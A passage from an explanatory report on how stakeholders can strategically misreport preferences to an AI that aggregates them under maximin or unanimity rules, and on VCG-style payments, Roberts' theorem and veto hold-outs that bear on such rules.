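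This also limits what a complaint can do. Someone who claims to be worst off under every option gets the option that their highest admissible weight supports, so this lie alone can't produce a result that no admissible weight supports. In the original example, where Ben values Y at 0.7, Y wins even when Ann's weight is 0.7. If she subtracts 0.4 from both her reports, Y still wins, by 0.21 to 0.20. To get X, she has to misstate how she compares the two options.

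Even with honest reports, maximin can pick an option that isn't the best at any admissible weight. If three options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the agent picks the third because its lowest weighted total is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for each of the others. But at every admissible weight, one of the first two has a weighted total of at least 0.5.

A general complaint works only if Ann subtracts more than 0.35 from both reports, whereas understating the new Y alone by a little over 0.2 would be enough. But a general complaint doesn't require her to know which option is the main rival to X, and with two people it can't hurt her, whatever Ben reports and however many options there are.

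When Ann and Ben rank two options differently, Ann values the option she prefers more than the other, and Ben values it less. So if her report is below Ben's for the option she prefers, it is also below his for the other. Her complaint therefore never lowers the score of her preferred option by more than it lowers the score of the other. If they rank the two options the same way, the one both like less can't win with or without the complaint. The complaint is thus a safe lie in the sense of Hartman and colleagues, although it works by lowering every report instead of raising it.

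The scale limits complaints, because reports can't go below 0. Ann can subtract at most 0.4, because that is the value of her least favourite option. Someone who truly values an option at 0 can't complain without distorting the differences between options. Ben can complain too, and if he subtracts 0.2 from both his reports, Y wins again, by 0.12 to 0.06.

The AI could make general complaints useless by subtracting each person's lowest report from all their other reports. But it would then lose the information about who is better off, which the maximin rule needs. An unwanted option could also affect the choice, as it can when the AI rescales reports.

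### A similar lie when the AI divides up goods

When an AI divides up goods, people can make themselves look worse off by scaling down the values they report. Carrero, Rodríguez and Rubio (2020), in *Measuring the benefits of lying in MARA under egalitarian social welfare*, study a rule that makes the lowest total utility as high as possible, which corresponds to using the full set of weights. They prove that, if reports are unrestricted, the best lie is to multiply all one's values by the same tiny number. The liar then appears to be the worst-off person even with almost all the goods, so the rule gives each of the others just enough to have some positive utility and uses the rest to raise the liar's utility.

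In a simulation with four agents and ten goods, with values between 0 and 100, an honest agent received three goods worth 221.08 to it. When it told the best lie, it received seven goods worth 434.94, and each of the others got only one. According to the values in the paper's tables, the lowest true total of any agent fell from about 184 to 51. The liar needed little knowledge of the other agents' values. Even when its estimates of them had random errors with a standard deviation of 99, lying still did clearly better on average than honesty.

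Requiring each agent's values to add up to 100 made lying much less attractive. An agent that lowers one value then has to raise another, and it may receive a good it doesn't want. None of the ready-made strategies tested worked. A search for the best tailored lie won the liar one extra good, raising its total from 34.22 to 48.79. But once the errors in the liar's estimates reached a standard deviation of about 4, it would have done better on average by telling the truth.

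*On The Hardness Of Lying Under Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2021) proves that the best lie is extremely easy to find when reports are unrestricted, but that simple limits on reports make the problem complete for a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The result concerns worst cases, so a search may still find good lies when there are few goods, as it did in the experiment.

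The rule in the experiment works because an agent that overstates a good may receive it. A fixed total would give less protection in Ann's case, because everyone has to live with the same option. It rules out a general complaint, but if she lowers her report for Y, she has to raise her report for X, and both changes help her. If her two reports must add up to 1, as her true ones do, she can get X in the original example by moving a little over 0.17 from Y to X. With more options, she could also move the points from Y to an option that has no chance of winning.

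### Reports without limits

A maximin agent that uses weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and accepts any reported number is no safer from a single liar than a fixed-weight agent. Ann can report 1,000 for X, which raises X's score by about 300, or −1,000 for Y, which lowers Y's score by about 700.

To cancel Ann's report of 1,000 for X, Ben has to report about −1,000 under equal fixed weights, but only about −430 under the maximin rule. Under maximin, blocking an option therefore takes a less extreme report than promoting one. But if Ann and Ben each want to block the other's favourite, each can always report a lower number, so neither has a best report.

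Once a general complaint has put Ann's reports below all of Ben's, exaggerating it further gains her nothing. Her weight is 0.7 for every option whether she subtracts 10 or 10,000. But if Ben complains as well, whoever subtracts more can still get the higher weight.

With the full set of weights, Ann cannot raise X's score above Ben's report of 0.2 by overstating, however large a number she gives. Understating has no such limit, so each person can veto any option by reporting a low enough number for it.

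### Evidence from rules that protect only the worst-off

Most research on strategic behaviour under maximin concerns the full set of weights, where only the lowest utility counts. MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training language models on feedback from several groups, also uses the full set. This is the extreme case, and the results may not hold for a narrower range such as 0.3 to 0.7.

Some results show that looking only at the worst-off person can make a truthful rule manipulable. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies groups that answer several yes-or-no questions together. Each member wants the group's answers to differ from their own on as few questions as possible. The paper proves that no strategyproof rule can always minimise the number of differences for the least satisfied member.

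An example from their proof shows how a member can gain by misreporting. There are six questions, and the group may answer yes to none of them, the first two, the first three or all six. Suppose one member wants no yeses and another wants yes to the first three. The maximin rule answers yes to the first two, which differs from the first member's wishes on two questions and from the second's on one. If the second member claims to want all six, the rule answers yes to the first three, because that result appears to differ from each member's wishes on three questions. The second member gets the answers they wanted by exaggerating how dissatisfied they would be with the compromise.

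Most known rules for linked questions are manipulable, so this theorem alone doesn't show that maximin is worse than the alternatives. But when the questions are independent, a majority vote on each one minimises the total number of differences, and nobody gains by voting falsely. The maximin rule is manipulable even then, as Botan and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Steven Brams and others.

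They also prove that, under the maximin rule, a member never does better by abstaining or by giving the opposite of their true answer to every question. Rules that minimise the gap between the most and least satisfied members are open to both of these cruder tactics.

Research on where to place a public facility finds the same contrast between sums and worst cases. Suppose three people live at kilometres 0, 4 and 10 along a road, and each wants a library as close as possible. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) explains that placing it at the middle person's home minimises the total distance and gives nobody a reason to lie. To minimise the longest distance, the planner has to build halfway between the two outermost people, at kilometre 5. The person at 0 can then get the library built at kilometre 0 by claiming to live at −10.

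A planner could insist on a truthful rule, but a truthful rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee a longest distance of less than twice the minimum. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) also covers objectives between the total and the longest distance, which are calculated by raising each distance to a power $p$, adding the results and taking the $p$-th root. The best guarantee such a rule can give is then $2^{1-1/p}$ times the objective's minimum. This factor is 1 for the total, about 1.41 for $p=2$, and approaches 2 as the objective approaches the longest distance. A range of weights gives a different family of objectives, but this result suggests that the loss from insisting on truth may grow gradually as the range widens.

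The loss can be much larger if the planner has only a short list of sites. According to *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020), no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible utility for the worst-off person in this case. An AI that chooses from a list of options is closer to this case.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) measures how much voters can gain by lying about which projects they approve. Each voter wants as much of a shared budget as possible to go to those projects. If the rule maximises total utility, no voter can gain by lying. If it maximises the product of the voters' utilities, known as Nash welfare, a lie can at most double the liar's utility. Under the egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off voter first, then the second worst-off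 and so on, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply the liar's utility grows in proportion to the number of projects.

In their simulations with 100 voters and 10 projects, at least one voter could gain by lying under the egalitarian rule in 97% to 100% of cases. The voter with the most to gain could multiply their utility by about 1.74 on average. Under Nash welfare, at least one voter could gain by lying in every case, but the average factor was only 1.11 to 1.18.

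The usual lie under the egalitarian rule was to hide support for projects that would receive money anyway. In one example, seven voters choose among projects a, b and c, and the rule gives half the budget to a and half to c. If a voter who likes b and c claims to like only b, the rule gives a third to each project, and the share going to projects this voter likes rises from one half to two thirds. Like Ann when she understates Y, the voter gains by seeming worse off under the result of honest reporting.

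Aziz and colleagues also study rules that add up transformed utilities, with each further unit counting for less as a voter becomes better off. However little such a rule differs from the plain sum, some voter can come arbitrarily close to doubling their utility by lying. Their proof doesn't cover maximin over a narrow range of weights, because the maximin formula is made of straight segments, and the weights it gives people change only when their order from worst off to best off changes.

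People may also find lies more easily under an egalitarian rule. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (Psomas and Verma, 2022) applies Troyan and Morrill's test to the allocation of indivisible goods, where each person's values must add up to 1. Under this test, a lie is obvious if it improves the liar's best or worst case. The rule that maximises total utility allows obvious lies with two people, but not with three or more if it has a suitable way of breaking ties. The rules that maximise the lowest utility or Nash welfare allow obvious lies for any number of people, even if they use chance.

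Under these egalitarian rules, the obvious lie is to claim to value only one's favourite item. In the worst case, an honest person gets only their least favourite item. Both rules first give as many people as possible positive utility, and someone who claims to value only one item counts as having positive utility only if they get it. Under the sum rule, someone may get nothing whatever they report, so no lie improves their worst case. The argument about the egalitarian rules is weaker for a range from 0.3 to 0.7, because leaving someone with nothing then lowers an allocation's score but doesn't rule it out.

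The harm to others depends largely on how much damage one low report can do. *Optimal Voting* (2026) proves that if voters are honest and their utilities are random, the best points-based rule for the worst-off voter in large elections is to have each voter vote against one candidate. Ianovski and colleagues simulated the damage one lying voter can do under 15 rules of this kind, using three measures of welfare and nine models of voters' preferences. They assumed that the liar knew all the other votes and cast the best possible false one.

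Rules that heavily penalise low rankings did well on egalitarian and Nash welfare when everyone was honest, but they lost the most when one voter lied. When preferences were random, the rule closest to the egalitarian ideal usually remained the best for the worst-off voter. When voters and candidates were points in space and voters preferred nearby candidates, letting each voter approve half the candidates worked better. In a test based on figure-skating judges' rankings, where one skater was clearly the best, a single liar could cause a worse result even among 100 voters, because the liar's last-place ranking outweighed the other judges' high rankings.

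One liar's power over a maximin AI in a larger group depends on how the AI extends its set of weights to that group. Suppose 99 people value an option at 0.9 and one liar reports 0. Under equal fixed weights, the option's score falls from 0.9 to 0.891. If no one's weight can be more than 7/3 times anyone else's, the score falls to about 0.879. If the only limit is that everyone gets at least 60% of an equal weight, the score falls to about 0.535, and the liar can block the option whenever another one scores higher than that.

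## Payments that make truth pay work for fixed weights but not for maximin

The theorems that rule out strategyproof choice assume that people face no penalty for lying. An AI that can charge people could make them lose more from a false report than they gain. This works if the AI uses fixed weights, but not if it uses maximin.

### Charging each person for the loss to others

The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in papers from 1961 to 1973. Each stakeholder pays for the loss that their report causes everyone else. To find that loss, the AI works out what it would have chosen without the stakeholder, and how much better off the others would have been. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, give a version for unequal weights.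 If the AI chooses $x^*$, stakeholder $i$ can be charged

$$p_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_x\sum_{j\ne i}w_j r_j(x)-\sum_{j\ne i}w_j r_j(x^*)\Big].$$

Suppose one point of utility is worth $100 to both Ann and Ben. With equal weights and honest reports, the AI chooses Y. Without Ben it would have chosen X, which Ann values 0.2 points more than Y, so Ben pays $20. He is still better off, because Y is worth $50 more to him than X. Ann pays nothing, since the AI would have chosen Y without her. If she lies and gets X, Ben loses 0.5 points, so she pays $50 for an improvement worth $20 to her.

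Honesty is best in general because of what remains after the payment:

$$u_i(x^*)-p_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[w_i u_i(x^*)+\sum_{j\ne i}w_j r_j(x^*)\Big]-\text{a term that } i \text{ cannot affect}.$$

The expression in brackets is the AI's weighted total, calculated with the stakeholder's true utility. If the stakeholder reports honestly, the AI maximises this total, so the stakeholder can't do better by lying, whatever the others report.

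The same holds at any other fixed weights, although the charges change:

| Ann's weight | Ben's charge for Y (worth $50 to him) | Ann's charge if she lied to get X (worth $20 to her) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $8.57 | $116.67 |
| 0.5 | $20.00 | $50.00 |
| 0.7 | $46.67 | $21.43 |

The AI has to give Ben's $20 to someone whose report doesn't count. If the money went to Ann, she would overstate X to just below 0.9 and collect almost $50, because Ben's charge depends on how strongly she claims to prefer X.

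VCG payments also fail when people coordinate their lies. Suppose a third stakeholder, Cat, has the same utilities as Ann, and all three have equal weights. If everyone is honest, Y wins, because Ben prefers it by 0.5 while Ann and Cat prefer X by a combined 0.4. If Ann and Cat both report 1 for X and 0 for Y, X wins. Removing either one's report would not change that result, so neither pays anything.

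### Roberts' theorem

In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that payments can make hardly any other rules truthful. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, set out the assumptions. There are at least three options, and the rule chooses each of them for some combination of reports. Stakeholders can attach any number to any option, and each cares about their utility for the chosen option minus what they pay. If payments make honesty best for everyone, whatever the others report, then the rule must choose an option that maximises

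$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x)+c(x).$$

The weights are fixed and nonnegative, and at least one is positive. The constant $c(x)$ gives each option a bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the reports. According to Carbajal and colleagues, it can represent values that the stakeholders' preferences leave out, such as the welfare of future generations.

Carbajal and colleagues also correct the converse, which fails if someone has a weight of zero. Suppose a rule always picks one of Ann's favourites and, when she has several, the one Ben likes least. This rule maximises a weighted sum in which only Ann counts, but Ben has a reason to lie. If every weight is positive, VCG payments always remove the reason to lie.

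The theorem doesn't directly cover Ann and Ben, because their utilities must lie between 0 and 1. Mishra and Sen describe a rule for two people whose utilities have the same limits and who face three options, a, b and c. Payments can make this rule truthful, although it isn't a weighted sum. It usually subtracts 1.5 from the total utility of a, then picks the option with the highest total. But if the first person prefers c to b by at least 0.5, and the second prefers b to c by at least 0.5, it picks c.

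That rule treats the three options differently. Mishra and Sen prove that among rules that treat all options alike, payments can make only weighted sums truthful, even when utilities lie between fixed limits. A maximin agent does treat all options alike, so with three or more options, no payments can make it truthful unless its set contains only one weight vector.

The proof turns the rule into a ranking of utility vectors such as (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Truthfulness requires this ranking to stay the same when equal amounts are added to both vectors. Ranking by a weighted sum has this property but ranking by maximin doesn't, which is why the general complaint described earlier can work on a maximin agent.

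### Two constraints that maximin can't satisfy together

With only two options, Roberts' theorem doesn't apply, but a simpler test does. Hold Ben's reports fixed. Suppose the AI chooses Y when Ann's utilities are $r$ and X when they are $r'$, and charges her $p_Y$ and $p_X$ respectively. For honesty to be best in both cases, the charges must satisfy

$$r(Y)-p_Y\ \ge\ r(X)-p_X,$$

$$r'(X)-p_X\ \ge\ r'(Y)-p_Y.$$

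Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves

$$r'(X)-r'(Y)\ \ge\ r(X)-r(Y).$$

So if a change in Ann's report moves the choice from Y to X, her report for X must not have fallen relative to her report for Y. Economists call this condition weak monotonicity, and any truthful rule must satisfy it. *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) proves that in auction settings the condition is also sufficient for rules that don't use chance.

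Maximin fails the test. In the earlier variant where Ben values Y at 0.6, honest reports make Y win by 0.46 to 0.32. If Ann then lowers her reported value for X by 0.41, to 0.19, and for Y by 0.40, to 0, X wins by 0.193 to 0.18, even though she lowered X more than Y.

No charges can keep Ann honest in both cases. If her true utilities for X and Y are 0.6 and 0.4, she will lie to get X unless X costs at least $20 more than Y. If they are 0.19 and 0, she will lie to get Y unless X costs at most $19 more than Y.

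Carbajal and colleagues give an exact test for two options. Once the others have reported, X must win if Ann's stated preference for X over Y is stronger than some fixed cutoff, and Y must win if it is weaker. Many rules besides weighted sums pass, including majority voting. The maximin agent fails because its cutoff depends on how well off Ann says she is. If she reports Y at 0, she must report X higher by just over 0.17 for X to win. If she reports Y at 0.1, the gap must be about 0.27, and if she reports Y at 0.4, no gap possible on the scale is enough.

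The unanimity rule passes this test when there are two options, one of which is the default. It compares only differences in utility, so Ann's cutoff depends on Ben's reports but not on how well off she claims to be. With three or more options and unlimited utilities, Roberts' theorem rules it out too.

Payments can still make lying to a maximin agent less tempting. If Ben reports 0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y and there are no payments, Ann can gain up to about 0.63 by lying. Charging her $40 more for X than for Y reduces her largest possible gain to about $23, and no other charges reduce it further. If her admissible weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, the best charges would limit her gain to about $6.

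### How close a truthful rule can come

With the full set of weights, where only the lowest utility counts, sometimes no truthful rule can even come close to the maximin choice. Mu'alem and Schapira (2015), in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, report that Bikhchandani and colleagues had already shown that no payments make exact maximin truthful, even in a very restricted kind of auction. Mu'alem and Schapira then prove that a truthful rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible minimum, even with two people and two goods.

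Suppose the planner wants to guarantee at least a tenth of the highest achievable minimum welfare. The first person values good a at 2 and good b at 0.1. The second values a at just under 4 and b at just over 1. The planner has to give a to the first person and b to the second, which leaves the worse-off person with just over 1. The reverse would leave the first person with only 0.1, which is slightly less than a tenth of that.

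Now let the second person's values fall to 0.1 for a and just under 0.01 for b. The best possible minimum is now 0.1, and the planner has to swap the goods because the second person would otherwise get less than a tenth of it. But the second person's value for a has fallen by about 3.9 and their value for b by only about 1, so the swap violates weak monotonicity. Similar numbers produce a violation for any share other than a tenth.

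With a narrower set of weights, an AI can come closer to maximin without giving people a reason to misreport. For Ann and Ben, an option's maximin score is always between 60% and 100% of its average utility. If the AI maximises average utility and charges VCG payments, reporting truthfully is in their interest, and the chosen option therefore has at least 60% of the best possible maximin score. The same guarantee holds for a larger group if everyone keeps 60% of an equal weight and the rest goes to the worst-off person. The guarantee shrinks as the range of weights widens, and reaches zero for the full set.

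The result also depends on whether the planner counts benefits or costs. Mu'alem and Schapira show that, with $n$ people, minimising the total cost with VCG payments keeps the largest individual cost within $n$ times its lowest possible level. No such guarantee exists for raising the lowest benefit.

### Exceptions

Payments can make truthful reporting optimal under a worst-case rule if each person has only one private number. Mu'alem and Schapira describe a network in which each node's only private information is its cost of forwarding a packet, and the planner wants to minimize the heaviest workload. With suitable tie-breaking, a node that reports a higher cost never gets more packets to forward, which is enough to guarantee that such payments exist.

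The same applies to Ben if the AI already knows that he values X at 0.2. He can then no longer pretend to be badly off under both options. Given Ann's honest reports, the maximin agent chooses Y whenever Ben reports a value for Y above about 0.286. Charging him about $8.60 for Y makes honesty his best choice, because at that price he wants Y exactly when he values it above that threshold.

Auctions for influence over the text a language model generates also rely on a single number, the bid. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), these auctions have truthful payments exactly when the rule for combining the bidders' wishes is monotone in each bid.

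Another exception arises when honesty only has to be best on average, given each person's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. *Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) studies the division of goods when the planner knows how likely each person is to have each set of values. It finds a mechanism that achieves the highest average fairness possible under this weaker kind of truthfulness. Fairness here means the lowest expected value anyone receives, so tossing a coin for a single good that two people each value at 1 scores one half rather than zero.

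Such a mechanism has to depart from the exact maximin choice when that choice would reward lying. For Ann and Ben, the exact rule violates weak monotonicity even when averaged over beliefs. Ann's general complaint is a safe lie, so if she thinks any report from Ben is possible, complaining raises her chance of getting X, even if she also states a very slightly weaker preference for it.

### Payments for preference feedback

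*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies these payments to the training of a language model shared by several groups, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which assigns a number to every possible answer. The developer trains the language model to maximise the total reward, minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

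Without payments, a group can gain by lying in most cases. If it sees some value in every answer, it can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite. Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG payment to allow for the penalty and prove that each group then does best by reporting its size and preferences honestly. If the reward models contain small errors, a group can gain by lying, but by at most twice the largest error multiplied by the group's size.

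An experiment with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, tested this on two tasks. In the first, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. In the simulated lies, a group exaggerated either its size or how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies gave the liar a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the benefit, so honesty was best in every case. To save computing, the experiment chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for every report.

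Sun and colleagues' method works because the objective is a sum. They note that it doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, the training method that protects the worst-off group.

People often find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on each. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates people's costs from such comparisons and bases the payments on the estimates. In its example, an electricity operator pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. The most a household can gain by lying is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions cuts it by about half.

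### When an AI could charge anyone

These schemes assume that money is worth the same to everyone, or that the AI knows how its value differs between people. If Ann is poor, she may offer only $5 for an improvement when Ben would pay $50 for one that matters as much to him. The AI can correct for this by giving her a higher weight, but it then needs a precise weight to calculate a charge. Landolt and colleagues' method also assumes that the planner knows how random each person's answers are, since this determines how strong a preference the answers imply.

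Charging is most plausible when stakeholders already pay for a service or receive money from it, as the groups and households in these two papers do. A hospital could hardly let patients pay to influence who receives a donor heart. Calculating the charges would also be a problem for a chatbot with millions of users, because exact VCG payments require training an extra model for each person or group, with that person or group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing models saved during training or stopping the extra training early. The first shortcut weakens the guarantee of truthfulness, and the second can produce negative charges, which the developer has to pay to the group.

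Paying people who lose out can give people a new reason to claim a loss. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models stakeholders who commit resources for or against giving an AI agent authority. It addresses this problem by compensating objectors only for harm that someone else has confirmed. An AI that can't use money might instead reduce the influence of unreliable people. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) mentions methods that gradually lower a worker's weight as their observed errors add up. But these methods require something to check reports against, and later events may never reveal how much Ann valued X.

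Payments can also encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer-prediction schemes, which pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. These might suit hired annotators who don't care what the AI does with their answers. But Ann does care, and getting X is worth $20 to her, so the scheme would have to make lying cost her more than $20.

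## Unanimity with a default option: harder to push, easier to block

Under the unanimity rule, the AI keeps the default option if even one admissible weight vector favours it. People who want to stop a change therefore need only one such vector, while people who want the change need there to be none.

### The two-person test

Suppose a change would give one person a gain of $g$ and the other a loss of $\ell$. If each person's weight can run from $0.5-d$ to $0.5+d$, the change looks worst when the winner has the lowest weight and the loser the highest. A change that raises the total at those weights also raises it at all the others, so the test is

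$$(0.5-d)\,g>(0.5+d)\,\ell,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g>k\,\ell\quad\text{with}\quad k=\frac{0.5+d}{0.5-d}.$$

For Ann and Ben, $d$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 7/3, or about 2.33. The winner has to gain at least $k$ times what the loser loses. With equal fixed weights, $k$ is 1.

Suppose Y is the default. If X replaced it, Ann would gain 0.2 and Ben would lose 0.5, so Ann would have to claim a gain of more than 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.17. The largest gain she can claim on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1, so she can't get X whatever she reports. A fixed-weight agent would switch to X once she claimed a gain above 0.5.

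Suppose X is the default. If the agent moved to Y, Ben would gain 0.5 and Ann would lose 0.2. Ben's gain exceeds 0.467, which is 2.33 times Ann's loss, so with honest reports the agent moves to Y. But Ann can keep X by claiming a loss just above 0.214, for instance by reporting that X is worth 0.615 to her instead of 0.6. With fixed weights, she would have to claim a loss above 0.5.

Ben can exaggerate too, but it doesn't help him much. Even if he claims the largest gain allowed, by reporting 0 for X and 1 for Y, Ann can block the change by claiming a loss of 0.43. If the AI accepted unlimited reports, she would still need to claim a loss of only three sevenths of whatever gain he claimed.

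| Ann's admissible weights | $k$ | Gain she must claim to replace Y with X | Loss she must claim to keep X | Cases in which someone can gain by lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.33 | 1.17 (impossible) | 0.21 | 34% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4 | 2.00 (impossible) | 0.13 (honesty is enough) | 22% |
| 0 to 1 | No limit | Impossible | Any loss | 0% |

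The last column uses the same random utilities as the earlier calculations and assumes that the other person is honest. Anyone who dislikes a change that honest reports would approve can always block it. Anyone who wants a change can force it only if the other person's true loss is below $1/k$. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, someone can profitably block in about 13% of cases and push in about 21%, compared with 25% each under fixed weights. Blocking is easier than pushing, but there are fewer chances to do it because the agent approves few contested changes.

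With the full set of weights, the agent leaves the default only if nobody claims a loss. The size of a claim doesn't matter, so the rule is a yes-or-no vote in which everyone has a veto, and with two options nobody can gain by lying. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) proves that a family of related rules is strategyproof. These rules choose between two candidates based on whether certain groups of voters all agree, and use a default if no such group does.

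When people exaggerate fully, even a narrow range of weights has almost the same effect as the full set. If Ann and Ben both report only 0s and 1s, a range from 0.45 to 0.55 lets either of them block any change. Ann also has little reason not to exaggerate. When she prefers the default, claiming the largest possible loss is a safe lie, because with two options it can never hurt her. It is also an obvious lie to tell, because it guarantees her the default, which honesty doesn't.

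Under the unanimity rule, a small lie that blocks a change can do much more harm than a small lie can under fixed weights. Ann exaggerates her loss by 0.015 and lowers the equal-weight total by 0.15. If Ben's gain were 1 and her true loss just under 0.43, the tiniest lie would lower the total by almost 0.29. Pushing a change through can lower the total by at most 0.21, compared with almost 0.5 under fixed weights.

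### Who can block in a larger group

With more stakeholders, the agent adds up everyone's gains and losses, and the weighted sum has to be positive for every weight vector in the set. Suppose one person claims a loss of 1 while everyone else gains $g$. If $m$ is the highest weight that the set allows this person, the change fails whenever

$$m\ \ge\ (1-m)\,g.$$

A person whose weight can reach one half can therefore block anything, because $g$ can't exceed 1. Ann and Ben can both do so. In a group of 100, the answer depends on how the AI extends its set, as it did for maximin:

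| Admissible set for 100 people | Highest weight for one person | One objector blocks if the others each gain less than | Objectors needed to block anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50 |
| No weight above 7/3 times another | 0.023 | 0.024 | 30 |
| Everyone keeps 60% of an equal weight | 0.406 | 0.68 | 17 |
| All weight vectors | 1 | Any amount | 1 |

The full set gives everyone a veto because it includes, for each person, a weight vector that ignores everybody else.

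The last column shows what happens when people exaggerate as much as they can. The AI then works like a committee with a supermajority rule. If no weight can exceed 7/3 times another, a change needs more than 70 supporters out of 100. If everyone keeps 60% of an equal weight, it needs at least 84. Research on committees that require large majorities or unanimity is therefore relevant to such an AI, although committee members vote rather than report utilities.

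### Holding out for concessions

Someone who can block a change can also sell their consent. Suppose again that a point of utility is worth $100 to both Ann and Ben, and that X is the default. Moving to Y is worth $50 to Ben and costs Ann $20. If Ann reports honestly, she gets Y and no compensation. If she blocks the move, she can offer to withdraw her objection if Ben pays her any sum up to $50. She would accept a little over $20, but she has an incentive to claim that she needs $45.

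The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this problem central to their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule for future decisions. The more people have to agree, the less harm that person can expect from decisions made against their interests, and under unanimity they can expect none. But reaching agreement also takes more effort, and the increase is steep near unanimity, because each voter then has a monopoly on a vote that all the others need. A sensible person picks the rule that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort.

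Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, describes a town-planning rule that in some places let the owners of 20% of the nearby property block a change in how someone used a plot of land. A single stubborn owner had little power, because the others might accept compensation and leave the protest too small. If the change had needed everyone's consent, that owner could have held out for the whole profit. An AI that keeps the default only when 17 or 30 people out of 100 object gives similar protection against one hold-out, but not against an organised group.

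Hold-outs become a greater obstacle as groups grow. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) show that when a decision needs everyone's agreement, and only each person knows what the change is worth to them, the probability that the group agrees to a beneficial change falls to zero as its size increases, provided these values are independent. Any scheme that compensates losers must rely on claims that nobody can check. In a large group, one exaggerated claim barely changes the chance of agreement, so everyone exaggerates, and the compensation they demand adds up to more than the change is worth.

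*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for a rule that adopts an option only if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise keeps a default. If participants can pay one another, an outcome that no group of them would want to upset must maximise total welfare. For Ann and Ben, that would be Y, with Ben paying Ann between $20 and $50, though they would still have to agree on the amount.

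In the laboratory, people usually reach agreement, but more slowly when everyone has to agree. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, put 48 students at Oxford in groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Each member proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and a random draw decided which proposal's vote counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity.

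Some of that difference is arithmetic, because three people must say yes instead of two, but individuals also became tougher. Standard theory predicts that people should be just willing to accept 30% of the money. They rejected offers at this level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. In return, they got fairer offers under unanimity, where virtually every proposal gave each person at least 30%. Under majority rule, 78% of the later proposals gave one person nothing. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), which reports a follow-up experiment, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules.

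People who can choose their own rule seem to avoid full unanimity. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let 17 groups of five decide how many votes a proposal would need, over nine rounds with different costs. On average, members asked for about 2.2 votes when votes were expensive and a bad outcome was cheap, and 3.7 in the opposite case. No group required all five votes, but the experiment charged groups for every vote they collected, which made unanimity expensive by design. Hoffer and Niederjohn also describe a 2000 study by Walker and colleagues in which unanimity came closer than majority rule to the highest total payoff, at least when members' preferences were symmetric.

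The European Union provides examples of hold-outs when the stakes are high. It decides most legislation by qualified majority but requires unanimity for foreign policy, enlargement and parts of the budget. *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* (Ovádek) records every publicly reported case since June 2011 in which a government blocked joint action that required unanimity. The count had reached 48 by March 2026, according to *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). Hungary cast 21 of these vetoes and Poland seven.

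Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that governments increasingly use vetoes to extract unrelated concessions, often over funds that the EU has frozen. The governments deny any connection and insist that the decision itself would harm their national interests. Like Ann, they overstate how much a change would harm them. Governments may also block a compromise they have already agreed to. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes how Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked money for Ukraine in March 2026 after promising in December not to obstruct it.

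The number of vetoes may understate the problem, since it leaves out private threats and proposals that nobody bothered to make. But governments often don't use their vetoes. *The prohibition on veto use*, a thesis on EU sanctions, argues that governments accept sanctions they would rather block, because they expect the others to retaliate if they veto. An AI's stakeholders may never meet one another, and if their reports are also confidential, nobody can punish a false objection.

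### Missed compromises

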